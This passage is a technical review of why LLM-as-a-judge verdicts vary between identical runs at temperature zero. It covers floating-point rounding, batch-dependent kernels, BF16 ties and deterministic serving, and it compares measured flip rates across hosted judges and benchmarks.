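Yagubyan chose a temperature of 1 to match ordinary use, but other evaluations run at that setting by default. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute released in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). The tool asks a language model to pass or fail single responses, so its verdicts are not preferences, but they can flip for the same reason. Its code did not set a temperature or seed for the grader, and the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Verdicts on borderline items then changed between identical runs. In the worst cases, disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, a nearly even split between pass and fail.

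Tamba went on to make 690 calls across two providers, three tiers of model and five sampling configurations. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the changes. It did not end them, and one or two of seven borderline items still flipped with top-k at 1. These seven were borderline cases, so the result doesn't say how often a whole safety evaluation would change. It does rule out sampling as the cause, because with top-k at 1 there is nothing left to draw. (*Safer or Luckier?* describes the same thing in preference judges at temperature zero and traces it to nearly equal logits for the two choices, which small differences in the arithmetic can tip.)

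Researchers may be unable to adjust the temperature of some judge models. According to Tamba, Anthropic has deprecated the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which is consistent with OpenRouter's statement that Opus 4.7 ignores it. Google still offers the setting for its Gemini 3 models. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that Google's developer guide recommends 1.0 and warns that lower values may hurt performance on complex tasks. That study had been running Gemini 3 on physics questions at 0.7 and repeated the work at 1.0. The same questions stayed difficult, but the experiment measured accuracy and did not test how often a Gemini judge would change its verdict.

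Software between the researcher and the model can also prevent the researcher from setting the temperature. *JudgeSense* (2026) ran Anthropic's Haiku as a judge on four tasks, first through direct calls and then through an agent harness, a program that manages the model's work and in this case hid the temperature. Consistency between repeats was lower through the harness, ranging from 0.68 to 0.91. Batching could also explain the drop, because the harness sent the items in groups of fifty, so each verdict had other comparisons in its input. The researchers also ran two more judges through the harness on the tasks with the largest and smallest drops. The results made them doubt that extra decoding noise was the cause, since noise should have degraded both tasks.

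Researchers who can choose the temperature choose different values. Li and colleagues list 0.1 and 1.0 as the most common settings in judge studies, and the original MT-Bench work used 0.7. For a single-token comparison with a gap of 1, two runs would give different verdicts 0.01% of the time at 0.1, 31% at 0.7 and 39% at 1.0. A flip rate published without its temperature is therefore nearly impossible to interpret.

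### Repeated scores at different temperatures

Some judges score one response at a time. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) used one to rate sycophancy, meaning how far a response went to flatter or agree with the user. They scored 30 items five times each at every temperature tested. The spread of the repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, on a scale where ordinary responses averaged about 6.

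The spread in scores grows almost in proportion to temperature. Suppose the spread is a standard deviation, scores follow a bell curve, and two responses differ by one full point on average. Scoring each response once and preferring the higher-scoring one would give the wrong order about 12% of the time at temperature 0.5, about 24% at temperature 1, and almost never at temperature 0.

Bohacek and colleagues were testing whether the judge could still rank responses that they had deliberately rewritten, in seven steps, to be more or less sycophantic. It could, and the correlation between its average scores and the intended order stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. Averaging cancelled the noise, much as it does in a benchmark's overall win rate.

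Temperature had a less consistent effect in *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026). Lau took real questions and answers from a company chatbot and had five models score each answer ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at 0. The models rated relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1, writing their reasoning before each score.

At temperature zero, the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores nearly vanished. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became noticeably steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly improved, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at zero than at 1. Average scores barely changed for any model, so lowering the temperature didn't make the judges more generous or more severe.

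Sampling can't account for the variation in the Claude scores at temperature zero, and Lau suspects something deeper in the models or their decoding. Formatting errors are another possible explanation. The models sometimes departed from the required output format, which led to miscalculated or invalid scores, and these would look like instability at any temperature. Lau's data are private and the results appear mostly as charts, so an outsider can't check how much this contributed. Ayyagari found Haiku 4.5's preference verdicts almost perfectly repeatable, but a score between 0 and 1 registers small shifts that would leave a choice between two responses unchanged.

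### Swapped answers, where temperature hardly matters

Sampling noise should grow with temperature, so researchers can vary the temperature to recognise instability that has another source. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, a benchmark in which a judge compares six answers to each of 650 questions, with every pair shown in both orders. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts disagree. It rises if the judge favours a position, but also if the judge is merely noisy, because the two verdicts are sampled separately.

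The measure hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9, which is strong evidence that noise is not the main cause. If the judges ignored order, swapping the responses would be the same as rerunning the comparison, and the disagreement rate would be about nine times as high at 0.9 as at 0.1, assuming the logit gaps between responses were evenly spread. A preference for one position, by contrast, adds to the logit of whichever response is there. When that addition is large compared with the temperature, the two orders give opposite verdicts at both low and high temperatures.

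One Sage result supports the same conclusion without a temperature comparison. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts 76.2% of the time. That is above the two-thirds ceiling for three verdicts, so noise alone could not have produced it. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a small Qwen model, 25.3% and 44.4%, are below the ceiling, so this comparison can't rule out noise alone as their cause.

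Feng and colleagues also ran two Qwen judges ten times each and found that the variance of the overall instability score was only a few millionths. The score is therefore reproducible, which they take as a sign that it captures the judge's lasting behaviour. But the low variance shows little about single verdicts, because the score averages 9,750 pairs. Even if each pair's result were a fresh coin toss on every run, the variance of the score would be only about 26 millionths.

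## Why can a verdict change when the temperature is zero?

Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so two runs on an identical comparison can give different verdicts only if the judge computes different logits. These differences begin with the way computers add numbers. How often verdicts change varies widely among hosted judges. The steadiest judge in Ayyagari's study had a flip rate of 0.13%, while outcomes changed on 21.2% of prompts in Yorke's study.

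### From a request to a flipped verdict

Computers store numbers such as logits in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent for the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains how this affects language models. In one of its examples, which keeps three significant digits, adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

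The order in which a computer adds numbers affects which digits it loses to rounding. If it adds 0.1 to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros) and then subtracts 1e20, it gets 0, because 0.1 is too small to register beside the larger number. If it subtracts 1e20 from 1e20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab also summed eight numbers that should cancel to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

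A judge's logits come from a long chain of such sums. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is the total of thousands of products. A kernel, the program that performs an operation like this on a graphics processor (GPU), splits the adding among the processor's cores to save time. One core might add a hundred products in order, or five cores might add twenty each before a final step combines the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round differently.

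Servers process many users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size affects how the kernel divides sums among cores. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but in a small one the kernel splits single sums between cores so that none sit idle. The sums in attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, can also split differently depending on whether the server reads a long prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reuses stored intermediate results from a prompt that opens with the same text. Judge prompts are good candidates for reuse because the comparisons in a run often open with the same instructions.

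Changing the batch size alone can change a result. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the multiplication with that row in a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row should have matched, but they differed by up to 1,669, on sums whose individual terms were as large as a million. Rerunning the test gave the same difference.

On a public service, the batch depends on how many other people are sending requests. Suppose the warfarin comparison reaches the server at noon with sixty other requests, and again at midnight with two. The kernels add numbers in a different order, and the logits of A and B shift slightly. The server would give the same results again for the same full set of requests, but the researcher sees only one of those requests, so the change looks random. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the same effect occurs in models that run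 on ordinary processors or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, as well as on GPUs.

The shift matters more in BF16, a number format that many models use. It stores each number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found BF16 logits on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. As a result, the two leading tokens tied exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, with a median of 1.16%.

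Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded the probabilities at a point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one answer, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, each had about 46.65%, and the model chose "have". In logits, the lead of "know" fell from 0.125 to zero, a change of one step between adjacent BF16 values.

A verdict can flip the same way. In the warfarin comparison, A leads by 0.4, or about three steps of 0.125, so a shift of one step would leave A ahead. If A led by a single step, the same shift would produce a tie, and a slightly larger one would change the verdict to B.

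### The older explanation from concurrent threads

Thinking Machines Lab disputes a simpler explanation that many engineers have given. In that explanation, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and each adds its share to the total as it finishes. Because the threads finish in an unpredictable order, the order of addition, and with it the rounding, would change at random every time. The lab quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of this explanation.

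Thread timing does not appear to be the main cause. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on the same GPU, and every result matched to the last bit. Timing can affect the order of additions when several threads add to one shared total through an atomic add, an operation that guarantees every contribution is counted but not the order. According to the post, the computation that produces a token typically contains no atomic adds, because kernel designers have found ways to avoid them with little loss of performance.

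That claim is slightly too strong. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes "classic split-K", a common way of splitting sums in matrix multiplication that does combine its subtotals with atomic adds. On a server whose kernels use it, the order of those adds can change from run to run. Even so, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues say a single device typically gives repeatable results, which agrees with the thousand matching multiplications.

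Giving a judge a server to itself would help distinguish the two explanations. Its verdicts would still change between runs if threads were responsible, but should repeat exactly if the batch is responsible, provided the server always groups the requests in the same way.

### A thousand identical requests

To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

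The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. This is the strongest evidence for the batch explanation, because a race between threads elsewhere in the computation would still have caused some variation. However, the result comes from one prompt on one model, and a commercial service may have sources of variation that this server lacked.

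The Feynman texts first split at the 103rd token, where two completions picked at random would differ only 1.6% of the time. But no text occurred more than 78 times in 1,000, so two random completions would differ somewhere at least 92% of the time. Nearly all of the divergence came in the last 900 tokens.

### Mixed hardware and expert routing

Verdicts can also vary when a service runs the same model on several types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues tested seven matrix multiplications on three generations of Nvidia GPU (the A100, L40S and H100) using Nvidia's standard library, and none gave identical results on all three. The library uses different kernels on different GPUs, and the special circuits that do the multiplying round in undocumented ways that vary by generation.

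Those differences were at most five millionths of the size of the output because the test used FP32, a 32-bit format. Rounding in BF16 is about ten thousand times coarser. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32.

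Different GPUs are known to produce different logits. Outsiders can't tell which GPU answered which request, so they don't know whether this contributes to the changes in a hosted judge's verdicts.

A restart may also change a verdict, even on the same GPU. Some software chooses its kernels by timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on one GPU, it picked a different kernel for one of nine problem sizes, because the candidates were almost equally fast.

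A change in the input can also look like nondeterminism. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so a test that runs past midnight sends the model different text. In tests, the new date alone made the outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts. Fixing the date avoids this problem when reruns of a judge are spread over several days.

Expert routing is another proposed cause. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny shift in those scores could send the token to a different expert, which could change the logits by much more than the original shift.

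Evidence that routing is this sensitive comes from experiments that add artificial noise. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that small, meaningless noise changes which experts the router picks, and that some layers are much more sensitive than others. *Variational Routing* (2026) measured the overlap between the experts chosen with and without noise in a Qwen model. At the higher noise level the overlap score fell to 0.532, so roughly 70% of the chosen experts stayed the same. Because the researchers chose the size of the noise, neither result shows how often rounding in a real server changes the routing.

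When Felicio compressed two mixture-of-experts models to 4 bits, routing changes accounted for 7% to 15% of the changed tokens, which suggests that routing is responsible for a minority of changes even when the disturbance is large. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is also a mixture-of-experts model. Once its sums came out the same every time, its text did too, so the router added no variation of its own. Routing can amplify a rounding difference, but nobody has shown that it changes verdicts independently.

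### When the verdict is the first token

If the judge gives its verdict at once, the rounding has only one opportunity to change it. Let D be A's lead over B in exact arithmetic, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the errors that two runs add to that lead. The runs disagree only if

D + δ₁ and D + δ₂ have opposite signs

A verdict can change at a temperature of zero only if the lead is smaller than the numerical noise. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.125, one step on the grid in the "know" and "have" example. Only verdicts with a smaller lead could then change, and at a temperature of 1 the judge would choose A in those comparisons between 47% and 53% of the time. If the leads in a benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 5, as in the earlier temperature example, 2.5% of comparisons have a lead this small. Their verdicts would differ in at most half of run pairs, so the mean disagreement rate would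 be no higher than about 1.3%. This benchmark is invented, but Li and colleagues' verdict-only judges had similar rates of 0% and 2% at a temperature of 0.01.

### When the judge writes a rationale first

At Felicio's median rate, a 300-token rationale would include three or four exact ties. Once a tie breaks differently in two runs, the judge continues from different text in each, and the final logits of A and B can differ between the runs by far more than rounding error.

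A simple model with invented inputs shows how this adds up. Suppose that, at each token, two runs that have matched so far have a 0.2% chance of diverging. Over 300 tokens, the chance that they diverge somewhere is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. Suppose also that the judge could write many different rationales for this comparison, and that 80% of them lead to A. If diverging amounts to drawing two rationales at random, the verdicts then differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The two runs disagree about 14% of the time overall. In general, with q as the chance of divergence per token, n as the number of tokens and p as the share of rationales that lead to A,

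disagreement rate = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] × 2p(1 − p)

The table keeps q at 0.2% and varies the other two.

| Length of rationale | Chance of diverging | Disagreement, p = 95% | Disagreement, p = 80% | Disagreement, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 100 tokens | 18% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 9% |
| 300 tokens | 45% | 4.3% | 14% | 23% |
| 1,000 tokens | 86% | 8% | 28% | 43% |

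With 1,000 tokens of reasoning and p at 80%, the judge disagrees with itself 28% of the time, close to the 32% it would reach if every run wrote an independent rationale. In this model, greedy decoding therefore makes a judge only slightly more repeatable if it reasons at length, but much more repeatable if it writes a sentence or two.

The 0.2% figure is plausible. Two Feynman completions matched at most 7.8% of the time over 1,000 tokens, so the average chance of diverging was at least 0.25% per token. The risk is concentrated at the few points where two tokens are nearly equally likely. The first 102 tokens, for example, never diverged.

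The assumption of a fresh draw is probably too pessimistic, because many divergences are trivial. Writing "Queens, New York" instead of "New York City" in a rationale, for example, is unlikely to change the verdict. If only one divergence in three changed the course of the reasoning, the 14% would fall to about 5%.

Exact ties may also explain an open question from Li and colleagues' experiment, which is why 6% of run pairs disagreed at a temperature of 0.01 when Qwen explained itself before giving a verdict. If Qwen's logits were rounded to BF16 values, any two tokens would be either exactly tied or at least one rounding step apart. At 0.01, a token one step behind is almost never sampled, but two tied tokens are equally likely, so the choice between them can change with the seed. An explanation of ordinary length would contain one or two such ties.

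### Different words, same verdict

The wording of an output changes much more often than the answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured both kinds of change in five hosted models. They gave each model eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. They counted the questions on which all ten outputs matched character for character, and those on which all ten gave the same answer.

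One of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions allows only two answers, like a preference judge that cannot declare a tie, though its questions are not preference comparisons. Its 250 questions ask whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. The table gives the results with no worked examples in the prompt and with three.

| Model | Same text, no examples | Same answer, no examples | Same text, three examples | Same answer, three examples |
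|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.4% | 94.4% | 46.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 91.6% | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.2% | 65.2% | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.8% | 83.2% | 64.0% | 98.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.2% | 77.6% | 50.0% | 84.8% |

Without examples, GPT-4o wrote the same text in all ten runs on only 15% of the questions, but it gave the same answer every time on 92%. Its waver fraction over ten runs, the share of questions on which its answer changed, was 8.4%. If every output was a readable yes or no, its mean disagreement rate was between 1.7% and 4.7%. Llama 3 8B changed its answer on more than a third of the questions.

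Answers were less stable on harder material. On college mathematics with worked examples, GPT-4o never produced the same text ten times, and it gave the same answer ten times on only half of the questions. (Reading answers out of free text brings errors of its own. On one set, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers appear to be less consistent than its raw text, which is impossible if identical text always yields the same answer.)

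In all five models, longer outputs tended to have less stable text and answers. The per-token model predicts this, although some of the effect may come from harder questions that prompt longer answers. Atil and colleagues suggest that limiting output length would make answers more repeatable.

The researchers could not look inside the hosted services, so they only speculate about the cause, but one side experiment fits the batch explanation. GPT-3.5 became more stable after they fine-tuned it (trained it further on their own examples). They suspect this was because other customers couldn't use the fine-tuned copy, so its queue held only the researchers' requests.

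A judge's verdicts can also stay the same while its explanations change. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three judges mark 100 answers to factual questions as true or false by comparing them with a reference answer. Over five runs at temperature zero, each judge's verdicts were consistent but its explanations varied. The prompt asks for the verdict before a brief explanation, so if the judges kept to that order, the changes in wording could not have affected the verdicts. A reference answer should also make most verdicts clear-cut, so judges that compare two good responses may be less consistent.

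*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found a similar gap in data-processing tasks, where the text of repeated outputs differed 1% to 7% of the time but the meaning was equivalent more than 99% of the time. A language model judged equivalence, so the second figure depends on how reliable that model is.

### A judge on a private machine

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, ran three small open-weight judges on two of their own GPUs. This is close to a control case because no other customers were sharing the hardware. The judges chose the best of five responses to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question, with the responses always in the same order.

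One study measured consistency with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing that equals 1 when repeated measurements agree perfectly. Omega was 1 for every judge on every benchmark at temperature zero, and ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at a temperature of 0.25.

The batch explanation predicts this result, but the design would have hidden some of the instability that hosted judges show. The prompt told the judges to give the letter of the best response before the explanation, so a single token decided each verdict and any divergence in the explanation could not change it. The experiment also grouped all unreadable outputs into one category, which can only raise omega. Repeating it with the explanation first would be a harder test.

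In one local test, Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B without the optimisations that hosted services use to save time, and got identical results every time. The hosted copy of the same model varied in both its text and its answers on all eight sets of questions.

Running a model on a private machine doesn't by itself keep verdicts from changing, because popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang still group requests into changing batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* includes a test of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that shared an opening. The normal version of SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials for one length of shared opening. A researcher who runs a large set of comparisons through one of these programs at full speed could see verdicts change with no other users involved.

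### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server with one GPU needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short requests in its normal mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal.

LMSYS built on the same kernels to add a deterministic mode to SGLang. With the two faster attention kernels, this mode took 34% longer than normal on average, and each prompt in LMSYS's tests gave the same output every time. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. When the post came out, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models and guaranteed identical results only on up to two GPUs working together. It also accepts a seed for each request, so a judge that samples at a temperature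 above zero can repeat its draws exactly.

Higher precision is another option. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the model in BF16 but calculates in FP32, which makes a near-tie less likely to be decided differently between runs. It doesn't remove the risk, and Cooper and colleagues point out that different GPUs still compute different logits with LayerCast. Their own kernels fix the order of addition for each problem size. In the matrix multiplications they tested, the kernels gave identical results on all three GPU generations, including for batches of up to 64 requests on the newest. The kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

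A judge's verdicts may be repeatable even if the rest of its server's traffic is not deterministic. Cooper and colleagues describe LLM-42, a 2026 system that generates text at full speed, periodically recomputes it in batches of a fixed size, and goes back to correct any token that differs. Only requests that require determinism need the extra computation, so a provider could offer it for judge calls and leave ordinary chat unchanged. The method works within a single type of GPU.

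## How often do hosted judges change their verdict at temperature zero?

If a service doesn't offer deterministic computation, the only way to learn how often a judge's verdicts change is to send it the same comparisons again. Two 2026 studies did this at temperature zero with nineteen hosted judges in total. In the larger group of seventeen judges, two runs disagreed on an average of 5.6% of comparisons on one benchmark and 8.7% on another. Rates for individual judges ranged from 0.13% to 16%.

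Evidence of the problem goes back at least to 2024. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, treated a judge's inconsistency as "flipping noise". In their model, the judge has an underlying choice on each comparison, and each call returns the opposite choice with probability q. If the returned verdicts match human labels on a share z of comparisons, the underlying choices match on

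(z − q) / (1 − 2q)

With q at 5%, if a judge's verdicts match 70% of human labels, its underlying choices match 72%. The model uses a single q for all comparisons shown in the same order. This is a rough approximation, because later studies found that verdicts never change on most comparisons and change often on a minority.

Wei and colleagues attribute the noise to sampling methods such as top-p and top-k. But according to Yorke, Wei's results show that GPT-4o's verdicts were not fully consistent even at temperature zero, so sampling can't be the whole explanation.

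### Four judges, ten runs

In September 2026, Ayyagari ran four judges on Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The responses came from ten models: three from Google, three from Anthropic, two Llama and two Qwen.

Each judge compared the candidates' answers with those of an early version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard (5,000 comparisons) and with those of a later version on AlpacaEval (8,050 comparisons). Each judge repeated every comparison ten times at temperature zero. Judges had to fill in a form with an explanation and then a verdict field that accepted only A, B or a tie.

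The paper reports the waver fraction for Gemini. For the Claude judges, dividing the disagreement rate by the conditional intensity gives it.

| Judge | Arena-Hard: disagreement rate | Waver fraction | Intensity | AlpacaEval: disagreement rate | Waver fraction | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 12.5% | 39.6% | 5.29% | 13.5% | 39.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.4% | 34.0% | 0.24% | 0.7% | 35.1% |
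| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 13.7% | 37.8% | 9.71% | 24.1% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 9.0% | 39.8% | not completed | | |

Two runs of Gemini disagreed on about one comparison in twenty, and about one in eight changed at least once in ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts as often as Gemini on Arena-Hard but nearly twice as often on AlpacaEval, so a rate from one benchmark may not carry over to another. Sonnet 4.6 has no AlpacaEval result because Ayyagari stopped that run to limit the cost of the experiment, which came to about $5,000 in total.

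On the third benchmark, MT-Bench, the judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two answers. Ayyagari then counted how often the higher-scoring candidate in a pair changed between runs on the same question, including changes to or from a tie. On opening questions, the rate was 0.74% for Haiku, 5.39% for Gemini, 12.15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 14.71% for Sonnet 4.6. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table, because each result depends on two scores and either can change.

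The rates were higher on MT-Bench's follow-up questions, at 7.54% for Gemini. Part of the increase arose because the judge saw each follow-up without the conversation before it, so an instruction to revise the previous answer had nothing to refer to.

### Why the 40% says little about the judge

Ayyagari's judges differ forty-fold in how often two runs disagree, but their conditional intensity is always between 34% and 40%. Conditional intensity leaves out comparisons whose verdict never changed, and steady and unsteady judges differ most in how many of those they have. The remaining comparisons are close calls, which split in similar proportions for every judge. Among Gemini's comparisons on Arena-Hard whose verdict changed, 26% had a single dissenting run out of ten, and half split 7–3 or more evenly. Sonnet 4.5's splits were similar.

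A simple model shows why more noise needn't raise the intensity. Suppose the judge's leads for one response over the other are spread evenly from zero upwards, and numerical noise shifts each lead a little on every run. Only comparisons whose lead is small relative to the noise can change. If the noise grows tenfold, so does the number of comparisons close enough to change, and the waver fraction rises with it. The leads in that larger group are still spread evenly between zero and the new limit, so the mix of even and lopsided splits stays the same.

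The model also predicts an intensity of about 35% over ten runs, however large the noise is, if the chance of each verdict follows the softmax curve with the size of the noise in place of the temperature. Ayyagari measured similar intensities for all four judges.

The waver fraction therefore carries nearly all the information about the judge, but it depends on both the amount of noise and the number of comparisons on which the judge only slightly favours one response. A judge that strongly favours one response almost every time will rarely waver, even on a noisy server. Ayyagari's data can't distinguish a decisive judge from a server with little noise.

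### What could have raised or lowered Ayyagari's rates

Ayyagari could only send requests and read the answers, so the experiment doesn't identify a cause. The paper lists expert routing, mixed hardware and batch-dependent rounding as possible causes. Ayyagari requested each model by its general name, not a dated version. The platform reported the same version throughout, but a provider can change its servers without changing the reported version.

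Some features of the setup could have moved the rates in either direction. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, 128 tokens. A larger budget might steady its verdicts by letting it finish its reasoning, or unsettle them by generating more tokens for rounding errors to affect. Truncating the Arena-Hard answers may have made them easier or harder to compare. Caching could only have lowered the rates.

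The most important limit on comparisons between judges is that they all ran on a single platform. If Google's service handles Claude models differently from Gemini models, the service causes part of the gap between them. The experiment included no OpenAI judge.

Ayyagari also works for Google, which owns the platform and makes the main judge. The central finding reflects poorly on both, which makes an obvious bias less likely. An outside check would still be useful. When the paper appeared, its verdict data were available only on request, with a public release in preparation.

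### Seventeen judges on two other benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity*, from June 2026, tested more judges with fewer runs. Its repeatability results cover seventeen judges, eight of them released in 2026. All seventeen ran at temperature zero, and the researchers switched off or restricted the reasoning mode of most models that have one. Ten judges repeated each comparison three times, and the other seven five times. The comparisons included 2,391 from MT-Bench and 350 from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose labels are based on which response is objectively correct.

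The paper's self-consistency score is the share of verdicts that match the majority verdict on their comparison, so subtracting it from 100% gives the share that disagree with the majority. The paper describes the "test–retest reliability" in a neighbouring column as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, but the numbers look like plain agreement between runs.

Subtracting the test–retest column from 100% should give the disagreement rate, as in this table. In three runs, a comparison that receives two different verdicts splits 2–1, so its minority share is half its disagreement rate. For all ten judges with three runs, the minority share is half the difference between 100% and the test–retest figure, allowing for rounding and an occasional three-way split. For the judges with five runs, the ratio is about 0.6, which is what a mixture of 4–1 and 3–2 splits would produce.

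| Judge | MT-Bench: majority match | Disagreement rate | JudgeBench: majority match | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 0.8% | 98.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 2.3% | 98.9% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 4.5% | 93.5% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.2% | 5.4% | 96.3% | 7.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.1% | 6.5% | 94.4% | 9.4% |
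| GLM-5 | 96.6% | 6.6% | 91.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 6.8% | 96.6% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.7% | 8.3% | 95.1% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.3% | 11.1% | 93.3% | 13.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 94.3% | 11.2% | 93.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean of all 17 judges | 96.9% | 5.6% | 95.0% | 8.7% |

Newer judges were not consistently more repeatable. The eight 2026 models include Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most repeatable judges on both benchmarks, and the two least repeatable on MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was more repeatable than GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench but less repeatable on JudgeBench.

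Fourteen of the seventeen judges were less repeatable on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and GLM-5's disagreement rate more than doubled. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. JudgeBench has only 350 comparisons, so small differences between judges on it mean little.

The researchers showed each pair in both orders, but the rates above seem to compare only runs that used the same order. Qwen 3 8B was the judge most sensitive to order on MT-Bench, so comparing verdicts across the two orders would have pushed its disagreement rate far above 0.8%.

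### Two studies of Claude Haiku 4.5 that disagree

Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their results for Haiku are hard to reconcile. In Ayyagari's experiment, Haiku's disagreement rate on Arena-Hard was 0.13%, about 27 times lower than Sonnet 4.6's. In *Reliability without Validity*, Haiku's rates on the two benchmarks were 6.5% and 9.4%, both slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6's.

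The benchmarks differ, but that should have affected both Claude judges. Haiku was also less consistent in Ayyagari's own pilot, which used 80 Arena-Hard prompts with two closely related Gemini models as the candidates. Its disagreement rate there was 2.86%, and its verdict varied on about 6 of the 80 comparisons, compared with about 19 of 5,000 in the main experiment.

Two other things might explain the main experiment's low rate. Haiku wrote its verdict as free text in the pilot but had to fill in the form in the main experiment, which may have made its verdicts more consistent. The platform may also have returned many stored answers in the main experiment. *Reliability without Validity* ran its repeats with caching disabled, but this seems to refer to the researchers' own software and may not have stopped a provider from storing answers.

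A researcher could distinguish between these explanations with a short test that runs Haiku on the same 500 prompts with the form and with free text, preventing stored answers in both cases. Until someone does this, the forty-fold range describes four configurations on one platform and is weak evidence that some models are inherently forty times steadier than others.

### Why the totals stay still

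Although Gemini's verdicts changed on about one comparison in twenty, its overall results changed little. Ayyagari scored each candidate by its win rate against the reference model, counting a tie as half a win, and compared all 45 pairs of runs. With each of the four judges, no candidate beat the reference in one run and lost to it in another. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs.

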